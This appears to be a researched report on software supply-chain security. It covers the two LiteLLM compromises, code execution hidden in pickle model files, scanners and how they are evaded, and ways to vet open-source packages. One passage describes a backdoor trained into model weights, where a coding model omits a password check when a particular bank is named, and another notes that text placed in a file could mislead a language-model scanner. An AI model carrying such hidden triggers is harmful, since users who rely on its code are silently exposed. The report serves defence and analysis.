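LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions while it investigated. It replaced the affected credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches from its repository and brought in Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. It also compared its last 20 releases with the source code and found no sign of tampering. Veria Labs, an outside security firm, confirmed this result.

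On 30 March LiteLLM announced a new release pipeline and used it to publish version 1.83.0. The pipeline ran tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. Penligent (2026) lists the other main measures, including Trusted Publishing for PyPI, signatures on Docker images, and Docker version tags that could not be moved to a different image. LiteLLM also said it was adding provenance records so that users could confirm a release had come from the project. These measures address the March attack well, because a file that an outsider uploaded directly would have no provenance record from LiteLLM's pipeline.

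LiteLLM also looked for flaws in the gateway itself. Veria Labs audited it, and LiteLLM fixed the problems that the firm and independent researchers found. The most serious one let people bypass authentication, but only on gateways whose owners had enabled an optional login method. LiteLLM also started a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and says it led to a report of a flaw in the code that checks users' keys. By August, according to Dholakia and Jaffer, the company had hired a Director of Security and was reporting 79 security fixes in one month.

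### October: a key that nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a mistake on 27 May. Someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public repository that contained the master key to a copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the change and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but it never revoked the master key.

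Overwriting the file did not secure the key, because someone could already have copied it, and GitHub can keep an overwritten change readable to anyone who knows its address. The key still worked on 10 October, four and a half months later, when the attacker used it to enter the agent platform.

The platform's agents needed access to GitHub to propose code changes. The platform held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository. LiteLLM could have given the agents a separate account with narrow permissions. The owner had already passed GitHub's two-factor login when creating the token, and GitHub didn't require anyone using it to log in again before making sensitive changes.

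Over the following days the attacker used LiteLLM's automated workflows to collect more secrets, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers. With several identities, the attacker could propose a change under one name and approve it under another.

The attacker next tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The release repository's approval rules were strict enough to block the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off.

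LiteLLM's release approval rule should have been another barrier. It normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish more often for a while and copy bug fixes into older versions. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

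Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the device requirement anyway. The requirement might still have helped, because removing it would have left another conspicuous entry in GitHub's records. LiteLLM believes that the attacker used separate tokens to avoid such entries. But switching off the repository's approval rules was also conspicuous, and LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malicious version was public, so a second warning would have been useful only if someone had been watching for it.

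The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, because it was early morning in California and colleagues had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that until then even the tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images. A company that had switched to the official Docker image because it was safe in March could have been exposed in October. The private release for LiteLLM's enterprise customers was unaffected.

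Like the agent-framework malware, this program ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud credentials, build secrets, saved browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database, and it installed a backdoor. Users had to delete the malicious file before reinstalling LiteLLM with pip, and then replace every secret the machine could reach.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 470 a minute while the compromised version was on PyPI, compared with about 780 a minute in March. The lower rate could mean that more users pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, but it is weak evidence because the counts come from different organisations and LiteLLM's normal download rate may have changed.

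Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use, which is consistent with LLMjacking. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and the attacker was still unidentified.

Early accounts of the cause were partly wrong. On the first day, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet. Two days later it replaced this explanation with Wang's but left the earlier text online as a record of the investigation.

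### What the March fixes did in October

The table compares how each measure would work against an attack like the one in March with what happened in October.

| Measure after March | Against an attack like March's | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned pipeline tools | Would probably keep out an altered scanner | Irrelevant, because the attack began with an exposed key |
| Separate environments for scanning and publishing | Would keep publishing credentials away from the scanner | Bypassed, because the attacker could start the publishing step |
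| Trusted Publishing | Would leave no long-lived PyPI token to steal | Apparently held against outside uploads, but the attacker published from inside |
| Separate release repository with strict approvals | Irrelevant to a direct upload | Held at first, then the attacker switched the approvals off |
| Signatures and provenance records | Would help users spot an upload from outside the pipeline | Bypassed, because the genuine pipeline produced the release |
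| Fixed Docker version tags | Irrelevant, because the official image was safe | Irrelevant, because 1.107.0 was a new version with a new tag |
| Audit of the gateway | Irrelevant, because the attackers used no flaw in the gateway | Irrelevant for the same reason |

The entry for Trusted Publishing is partly an inference. Wang's account doesn't mention a stolen PyPI credential, and an attacker with one would have had little reason to go to so much trouble over the release repository. The March fixes seem to have made the attack harder. In March one stolen PyPI token was enough to publish the files, whereas the October attacker needed control of the GitHub organisation and spent 11 days inside LiteLLM's systems. That gave LiteLLM more chances to notice the attack, but nobody noticed it in time.

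In both attacks, LiteLLM had left a powerful credential in a less protected system that didn't need it. In March a security scanner could read the PyPI token, and in October an experimental agent platform held the organisation owner's token. The new pipeline was designed partly to limit what each package could access and to reduce the number of sensitive credentials in its environment. If LiteLLM had applied the same principles to the agent platform, the master key would have given the attacker much less.

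LiteLLM may have missed the platform because of timing. Its list of announcements shows a public preview of the managed agents platform in May, well after it had redesigned the pipeline. After a failure, a company needs to check its other systems for the same mistake, including new ones as it builds them.

The step that failed in May, replacing exposed credentials, was even simpler. It was among the first things LiteLLM did after the March attack, and in May LiteLLM recognised that it needed to do it again. But it had no effective check that the replacement was complete. A basic test would have been to try the old master key and confirm that it no longer worked.

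### Changes since October

LiteLLM responded to the second attack much more broadly. It locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not touched. It also assumed the attacker had taken all of LiteLLM's credentials and began revoking them, including those on vendors' systems.

On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images. On 30 October it published *What we are changing after October 21*, which addresses why the March hardening failed to prevent the second attack and what the company would do differently. In November it stopped using a stored signing key. Signatures now identify the workflow that produced an image, so there is no permanent key for an attacker to steal.

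In the release notes of 4 December, which Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, LiteLLM tells users to check that an image came from the release workflow on the main branch of its release repository. This check would help against someone who tried to sign a malicious image elsewhere, but it would probably not have stopped the October release. The attacker altered what the genuine release process fetched, so a malicious image could have passed the same check. To prevent a repeat, LiteLLM would have to make it harder to switch off the approval rules with a single token stolen from an owner, or make sure that someone sees an alert before a release goes out.

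LiteLLM has also started offering fixes for severe security flaws privately before publishing them, and the security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed its code. On 2 November it announced changes to how often it publishes and a trial of a long-term support version, which a project maintains for longer than its ordinary releases. LiteLLM had gone from version 1.83 to version 1.107 in less than 30 weeks, and it had relaxed the approval rule partly to publish even faster. A slower schedule should reduce that pressure. But maintaining an older version means copying more fixes into it, and that kind of work was another reason LiteLLM had relaxed the rule.

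## Why can loading a model file run hidden code?

The LiteLLM attackers hid their code in a software package, which people expect to run. A model file looks more like plain data, but many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can run commands on the computer of anyone who loads the model.

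### Instructions and numbers

Suppose a model has one layer with six weights, arranged in two rows of three. A safetensors file for this model would hold a short header and 24 bytes of numbers, four bytes for each weight. The header would give the layer's name, the type of number, the shape, and where in the file the numbers start and end. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for encrypting such files, notes that the format leaves no room for executable logic, so a program that opens the file only copies the numbers into memory.

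A pickle file for the same model would be closer to a recipe: fetch the PyTorch function that rebuilds a grid of numbers, call it with this shape and these numbers, attach the layer's name to the result, and stop. A small interpreter inside Python follows the recipe. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the recipe can name almost any function that Python can import. A malicious file can therefore name a function that runs an operating-system command, and the interpreter will call it in the same way as it calls the functions that rebuild the model.

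People also like pickle for this flexibility, because it can save nearly any Python object, including a model's structure and unusual parts. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a file with only weights is less convenient, because the user must first set up the model's structure from code obtained elsewhere. Some other formats can run code too, including certain files from the Keras and TensorFlow frameworks, but Kellas and colleagues found that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle.

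### How much of Hugging Face still uses pickle

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 44.9% contained a pickle file. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. The 2.1 billion overstates how often people open pickle files, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version. Repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million downloads.

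*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. This does not show a fall from 44.9%, because the earlier sample included repositories of any age. New models may well use pickle less, but people can still download the old ones. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

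### Malicious models and researchers' tests

Counts of malicious models are hard to interpret because security researchers also upload files that run code, often to show that it can be done. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with real, harmful payloads. But it also reported that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters trying to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. JFrog later told Ars Technica that ten of the models were "truly malicious", according to a repost by l33tdawg (2024).

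Other early searches found similarly small numbers. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 14 of the 86 files its tool had flagged were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that would let an outsider control the computer, but some of the others only printed text or opened a web browser.

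Ali and Case (2026) report the newest count of malicious models in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. They found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones. The Hugging Face total is therefore 146 in about 329,000, or roughly one in 2,250.

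Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware, or about one in every 82,000 models scanned. The other 142 were not necessarily all researchers' tests, but many files that count as malicious do little or no harm. When Ali and Case ran the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, 23 worked as written but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text.

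The true number of malicious models is probably higher than 146, because Ali and Case's tool misses some. To check it, they ran other scanners on 10,000 models and inspected every flagged model. They confirmed eight as malicious, and their own tool had caught five of them. Of the four real attacks, one gave its author remote control of the victim's machine and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. Another was downloaded 126 times within an hour of being posted, though some of those downloads may have come from automated scanners.

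### Scanning on the model hub

Hugging Face scans every upload with several tools, including the general virus scanner ClamAV, the pickle scanner PickleScan and commercial scanners from JFrog and Protect AI. It then labels the files, but when JFrog wrote in 2024, users could still download a file marked "unsafe".

A typical pickle scanner reads the instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. This is fast, but a function's name is weak evidence of how the file uses it. Many harmless image-recognition models in the YOLO family use Python's getattr function to look up parts of the model while rebuilding it. An attacker can use the same function as a step towards running a command, but a scanner that flags it will raise many false alarms.

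Qin and colleagues found 21 files in the popular repositories they studied that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe", and all 21, mostly YOLO models, were harmless. A malicious model is unlikely to reach 1,000 downloads a month, so this result doesn't show that the label is always wrong. But Hugging Face had also marked about a third of the scanned files "caution", and users who keep seeing warnings on good models have a reason to ignore them. Ali and Case saw the same problem when they checked 10,000 models. Four scanners together flagged 565 models, but only eight were malicious, which is about 70 false alarms for each malicious model.

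Scanners also miss attacks. The four scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in the spring. Ali and Case also tested 29 published evasion methods, and the best scanner caught 19 of them. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported a new attack with a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. At least one real attacker has used a published evasion method, in the model with 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged that model during those three days.

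Two newer scanners look at what a file does with a function. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model in an isolated process and watches for harmful actions, such as reading a password file and sending its contents to another computer. It takes about 12 seconds for a typical model and raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models. An attack that waits for a particular input or date could get past it.

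DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether the steps look like normal model loading. On its developers' own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones. The result depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92, most of them obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

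### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch has a restricted loader, called weights-only mode, that refuses any file needing a function outside a short list of permitted ones, so an attacker can't get past it just by finding a dangerous function that nobody has thought to ban. PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

A critical flaw in this mode became public in April 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, records that a model file could still run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and that version 2.6.0 fixed the problem. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the advisory by Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw. Zhou noted that people were using the mode to protect themselves because PyTorch's own documentation described it as safe. A company that relies on restricted loading therefore has to check which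 version of PyTorch it runs as well as whether the mode is on.

Reports differ on whether the corrected loader is secure. Pradhan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that one of their attacks evaded it, but Qin and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had found a way to exploit its list of permitted functions.

The more common problem is that the loader rejects good models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that needed a forbidden function. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times a month. Users can permit more functions by hand, but they have to work out which ones are safe themselves. Some libraries switch the restriction off instead. The language library flair does this to load its own models, so its users depend on scanners again.

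### Converting models to a safe format

Someone with a pickle model can load it once in an isolated environment and save the weights as safetensors. The new file contains no pickle instructions to run when someone loads it. Kellas and colleagues regard safetensors as secure and note that it has passed independent audits.

Conversion protects users only if they load the converted file. Publishers often leave the old pickle file in the repository for older software, and a program may still load it. Pickle files can also reappear when people adapt a model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of all three with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. A company that wants to avoid pickle should set its software to refuse pickle files rather than rely on a safetensors file being present.

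Some models are also hard to convert, since other software may not support all their parts. Users of these models need a safer way to open pickle files.

### Loaders fitted to one library

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It starts from the kind of model the user expects, such as a flair text model, and reads the library's source code to find what parts that model can contain. It then examines each part in the same way until it has listed everything needed to rebuild the model. A second, much shorter list covers the functions that the file may call. For flair, the first list had 1,186 entries and the second had 62.

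PickleBall enforces these lists while the file loads. If the file refers to something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This lets it load many harmless models that contain leftovers from training, such as settings the finished model never needs.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Ali and Case later ran several scanners on the same files. The table combines the results of both studies.

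| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless files refused or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Lists and other patterns | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Watches the running model | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | One list of permitted functions | 84 | 95 |
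| PickleBall | A list for each library | 84 | 51 |

ModelShield's score looks worse than it is, because most of the files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran. Others failed because the test machine lacked the right software, and ModelShield caught five more once Ali and Case installed the missing packages.

The refusal rates depend a lot on which models were in the test. PyTorch's mode refused every model from four of the 16 libraries (flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO) and loaded every model from the other 12. A company that uses none of those four might have no trouble with PyTorch's mode. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of the 14 PyAnnote models, but it refused 44 of the 63 YOLO models, mainly because they used inconsistent names for the same functions.

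PickleBall took about 14 seconds to prepare the lists for a typical library and added less than 3% to loading time, but Kellas and colleagues had to adjust the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. Its perfect score against malicious files should be treated with some caution because none of those files was designed to defeat it. An adaptive attacker would try to do harm using only the permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

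### Code and settings that come with the weights

A model with a new design often needs Python code that standard libraries don't yet include, so its publisher puts the code in the same repository as the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, even if the weights are in the safetensors format.

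Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They traced which Python files could run during loading and ran several model-file scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, on the repositories. The scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs at load time, but this is poor evidence that the code is safe, because they mainly examine saved model files and not the Python code beside them.

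General code-checking tools raised alarms, but few pointed to an attack. One tool flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, mostly for a minor habit in how programmers check for errors. A search for known malware patterns matched 7%, but most matches only identified an unusual file format. Harmful code would still be hard to notice among so much unreviewed code. None of the five model hubs in the study fully isolates custom code when it runs. Siddiq and colleagues also found that many developers thought the option only let the library read descriptive information. Users who need a model with custom code can read the code first, pin the exact version they read, and run it on a machine that holds no valuable keys.

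Smaller text files can also change what a model's users see. A prompt template arranges the user's question before the model receives it, and a configuration file holds settings such as how the model chooses its next word. Scripts that come with a model may also edit its answer before the user sees it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) showed, in tests on 15 language and image-and-language systems, that a script and a configuration file could together alter the output without changing the model's weights. The change depended on both files, so someone who inspected only one could miss it.

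The attack works only if the running system also has a secret key that the attacker chose, so someone who published the files would still need a way to get that key into a stranger's system. The script is executable code, so part of the danger is the same as with any custom code. Still, a company that checks only the hash of the weights would not notice a change to either file. It needs to pin and review everything it downloads with the model, and signatures can help only if they cover those files too.

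### Behaviour trained into the weights

Suppose someone trains a coding model to leave out a password check whenever a request mentions a particular bank. Its safetensors file could have the same header and size as a version without this behavior, but contain different numbers. Loading the file would run no commands, so a pickle scanner or a restricted loader would find nothing to flag or block. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of manipulation from what PickleBall tries to prevent.

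Cesarano and Monperrus explain the difficulty by distinguishing files that spell out behaviour, such as scripts and templates, from trained models. A reviewer can read a script and work out what it will do, but can't do the same with billions of weights. Retraining the model isn't a conclusive check either. A second run with the same data and code generally produces slightly different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

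Users have to run the model and examine its answers to look for trained behaviour, and they can try only a small share of the possible requests. A tester who never mentioned the bank would probably see an ordinary coding model.

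## What can be checked before a package is used?

Suppose the company with the parental-leave chatbot wants to add an open-source library that reads scanned PDFs, because part of its staff handbook exists only on paper. It can start with quick questions about the project, then examine the code in ways that take more time and resources.

### Need and name

The company should first decide whether it needs the library. Its developers may already have a package that reads PDFs. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others, so turning down one library can keep out dozens of packages. Writing the code in-house instead takes time and can introduce new flaws, especially for a job as intricate as reading PDFs.

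The developers should then check the package's name by following the link from the project's own website to its registry page. This takes a minute or two and protects against typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that looks like a popular one. PyPI (2025) reports that it now flags possible typosquatting automatically when someone creates a project. Checking the name doesn't help when an attacker publishes under the genuine one, as happened in both LiteLLM attacks.

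### Project health

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a free tool called Scorecard that examines how a project is run. Among other things, it checks whether someone reviews changes before the project accepts them, whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities, and whether its automated workflows contain dangerous patterns.

Each check gives a score from 0 to 10. Some award points in tiers, such as the check on how a project protects its main code branch. OpenSSF gives three points for stopping people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. A project can reach six by also requiring a reviewer, but it gets no points for a tier until it has completed all the tiers below it.

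Scorecard then calculates a weighted average. According to OpenSSF, checks for critical risks have a weight of 10, high risks 7.5, medium risks 5 and low risks 2.5. Suppose a project is scored on only four checks: 10 for safe workflows (critical), 0 for code review (high), 10 for maintenance (high) and 10 for having a licence (low). Its total is (10×10 + 7.5×0 + 7.5×10 + 2.5×10) / 27.5, or about 7.3. An abandoned project that used to review every change would also get 7.3 if its other two scores were the same, because code review and maintenance have equal weight. A company should therefore look at the individual checks that matter to it, and OpenSSF gives a similar warning about its totals.

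Looking up a Scorecard score is usually free, since OpenSSF scans a million important projects every week and publishes the results. But Scorecard examines the source repository, and the file on the registry may differ from it, as it did in the March attack on LiteLLM. Scorecard also can't check whether maintainers use two-factor login, because GitHub and GitLab keep that private.

Low scores are hard to interpret for AI research code. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* points out that many useful packages come from small academic projects with few contributors and irregular maintenance, so they score poorly even if they are harmless. A good history can also mislead, because attackers may take over the accounts of legitimate contributors. Partly for this reason, Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues left maintainers' history out of the malware detector described in *MOLOT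 System Card* (2026).

### Known vulnerabilities

A vulnerability scanner can quickly compare the PDF library and its dependencies with the public catalogue, and it will often find a match. *PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) analysed 378,573 PyPI packages and found that 4,655 (1.2%) required at least one dependency version with a known vulnerability. It also found that 141,044 packages (37%) permit a vulnerable version, which is less alarming because the installer may choose a corrected one.

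Many warnings concern code that the application never uses. Reachability analysis traces function calls to find out whether the application can reach the flawed function. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested this on 12 popular projects in the Go language and reduced 121 reported vulnerabilities to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions, but most advisories for other languages don't, so someone often has to look them up by hand.

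Reachability analysis can also miss a real danger, because programs sometimes choose which function to call only while running. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites 11 warnings about the medical-records system OpenMRS in which the analysis found the dependency unused, although the project's own tests ran the vulnerable code. It is safer to use reachability to decide what to fix first than to use it as a reason to ignore a serious flaw.

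Many Python packages include compiled libraries written in other languages. These may not be on the list of Python dependencies, so scanners that read only that list can also miss flaws in them. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) found 39 packages whose Python code could reach a flaw in a compiled library they contained. PDF and image tools commonly include such libraries, so the company should ask what is inside the package file.

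### Licences and LibVulnWatch

A licence check protects the company from legal trouble, such as finding out after a product is finished that it must publish some of its own code. Scorecard checks only whether the project declares a licence, so someone still has to read the terms, which takes minutes if the licence is familiar but may require a lawyer if it is unusual.

*LibVulnWatch* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to research a library's licences, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulation. For each area, it searches public sources, drafts its findings, and searches again if there is too little evidence. It then gives a rating from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). With GPT-4.1 mini, this cost about ten cents per library.

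In a test on 20 AI libraries, including PyTorch, vLLM and LangChain, the reports covered 57% to 88% of the applicable Scorecard checks and added 4 to 19 findings per library that Scorecard did not have. They sometimes missed simple facts that Scorecard had found, such as whether a project ran automated tests, so it makes sense to use both.

The ratings are less helpful for choosing a library. All 20 libraries received the worst rating for dependencies, and 17 received the worst for security. The system rates each area by its most worrying feature and counts missing information as high risk, so a careful project without a published inventory can rate as badly as one with vulnerable dependencies. The extra findings also include missing compliance documents, so LangChain's 19 may not all be flaws in its code.

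LangGraph, a library for building agents, got the worst rating for its licence. Its repository has a permissive MIT licence, but the system found a connection to LangChain's terms of use and warned that these might also apply. The warning could be useful or a false alarm, and the company would need a lawyer to find out which.

### Comparing the package with its source

The company can download the package file, unpack it and compare it with the source code for the same version. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, recommends doing this for critical components. This comparison would have exposed LiteLLM's malicious March releases and the first compromised Ultralytics releases, where the harmful code was added during the build.

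Comparing a package with its source code takes minutes if the package is written entirely in Python. It is harder for compiled code, because two untampered builds of the same source can produce different files, and some projects generate extra files as they build. Even a package that matches its source can be harmful if an attacker has put harmful code into the source itself.

### Automatic code reading

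Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can identify what code is able to do, but they have trouble determining whether its author intends harm, because harmless packages also start other programs and send data over the internet. A tool that flags all such actions will catch most malware, but it will also flag a great many harmless packages.

In the best recent comparison, Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table gives some of the results, including those for three tools that go beyond static analysis.

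| Tool | How it works | Malicious packages caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static | Flags sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Packj, trace | Also runs the package | 95.5% | 56.8% |
| GENIE | Requires strict evidence of data theft | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| SAP, decision tree | Learns from file statistics | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| GuardDog | Follows data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 97.0% |
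| SocketAI | Asks a language model | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar known attacks | 93.8% | 98.2% |

GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, so it is a reasonable first scan for the PDF library's dependencies. But it detected only 7% of packages that generated and ran new code at runtime, which its rules were not designed to find.

Some attacks leave little code to analyse. In 21% of the malicious packages, only the installation commands were harmful, not the JavaScript files. npm runs these commands automatically, but users can turn them off. Guo and colleagues recommend doing so for untrusted packages, though some legitimate packages won't install properly without the commands.

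GuardDog's result may overstate how well it detects malware. The researchers used GuardDog and another tool to find the suspicious code that experts then judged, so the test may have favoured malware that these tools recognise. GuardDog did far worse in *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors on Python packages. At a setting that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless packages, GuardDog caught 6.6% of the malicious ones, while the best machine-learning model caught 95%. The two studies used different packages and settings, so a company can't use either study's GuardDog result to predict how well the tool would work on its own dependencies.

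The machine-learning model could also be evaded. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote the malicious packages to look different but do the same things, the model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training the model on rewritten packages raised the rate to 87% against the same kinds of disguise. Most real attackers haven't needed to go to this much effort, since Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of the malicious packages they studied.

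Detectors also become less accurate over time. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. By then, malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code. A company that buys a detector should therefore ask how it performs on attacks from the past few months.

### A run in isolation

The company can also install the PDF library on a disposable machine that holds no real keys, give it some sample files, and watch what it does. A PDF library has no obvious reason to open the folder where developers keep their login keys or to contact an unfamiliar server. Watching the package run can reveal harmful behaviour that is hard to recognise in disguised code. Packj's version of this test took about 18 seconds per package.

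Running a package normally can miss malware that waits for a certain date or acts only on a build server. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to avoid this by exploring many possible paths through a program. Its developers scanned new PyPI uploads for 90 days from August 2025. The scanner flagged 222 packages, and they confirmed 212 as malicious. People or automated systems had already downloaded those packages 91,648 times. The scanner missed some password-guessing tools that PyPI later removed, perhaps because such tools attack other people's computers rather than the user's own.

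### Review by a language model

A language model can read code and explain why it looks suspicious, but the results depend a lot on its setup. SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, yet SocketAI caught 44% of the malicious packages and IntelGuard caught 94%. SocketAI prompted the model to challenge its earlier judgements, which often led it to clear real malware. IntelGuard gave it examples from a collection of over 8,000 threat reports. Some of those reports may have described packages in the test, which would have made the task easier. Guo and colleagues also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description for the test, so the commercial service may do better.

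*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models using five ways of writing the prompt. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The models' averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. A plain request averaged 0.74, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 0.23. The models rarely missed malware, but in about half of the set-ups most of their alarms were false.

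These results are weak evidence about current models. The test had only 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, and the harmless packages had at most 260 lines of code. The best model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and most of the others were small. A finding from a separate test should stay relevant for longer. The models failed to mention typosquatting in 75% of the cases where it was present, because the code alone doesn't show which similar names are popular. A company can fix this by giving the model the results of its own name check.

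A model can also miss harm outside the code it reads. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a package whose code only started a separate script, which contained the attack. The same detector would also miss a harmless-looking package that installed a malicious dependency. The company therefore needs to give the model every file and screen the dependencies too.

Helsing, a defence technology company, uses language models to screen packages. A small model, trained on malware, scans each package first. If it flags a package, a large language model reviews the files. If both models flag the package as malicious, a security engineer makes the final decision, with help from an AI agent that researches the package's background. Helsing found that smaller open models raised too many false alarms in the second step.

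It bans obfuscated code and home-made cryptography as well as obvious malware, and packages may not send data to unverified systems or run code downloaded from them. Helsing says the process greatly reduced review times and uncovered unwanted data collection, but it gives no detection rates. The design saves money because the expensive model sees only a few packages. However, the large model never sees the problems that the small model misses, so Helsing would need to send it a random sample of cleared packages to learn how often the small model misses something.

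### Human audit

People can judge whether a suspicious action makes sense for the package's purpose. When Guo and colleagues prepared their test, three experts reviewed 7,787 packages that earlier collections had labelled malicious and found that 1,367 of them (18%) were not malicious. The review took about 287 hours of expert time, or just over two minutes per package. It was this quick because the experts looked only at the parts of each package that tools had flagged.

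Reading all the code is much slower. A reviewer who managed 400 lines an hour would need 25 hours for a 10,000-line library, and part of that work would be out of date after the next release. The company should probably save full audits for the components that could do the most damage. For the PDF library, a reviewer might read the installation commands, the code that opens files and anything that uses the network.

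### Why most alarms are false

Malicious releases are rare, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100,000 releases are malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will find 19 malicious releases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so under 2% of its alarms will be correct.

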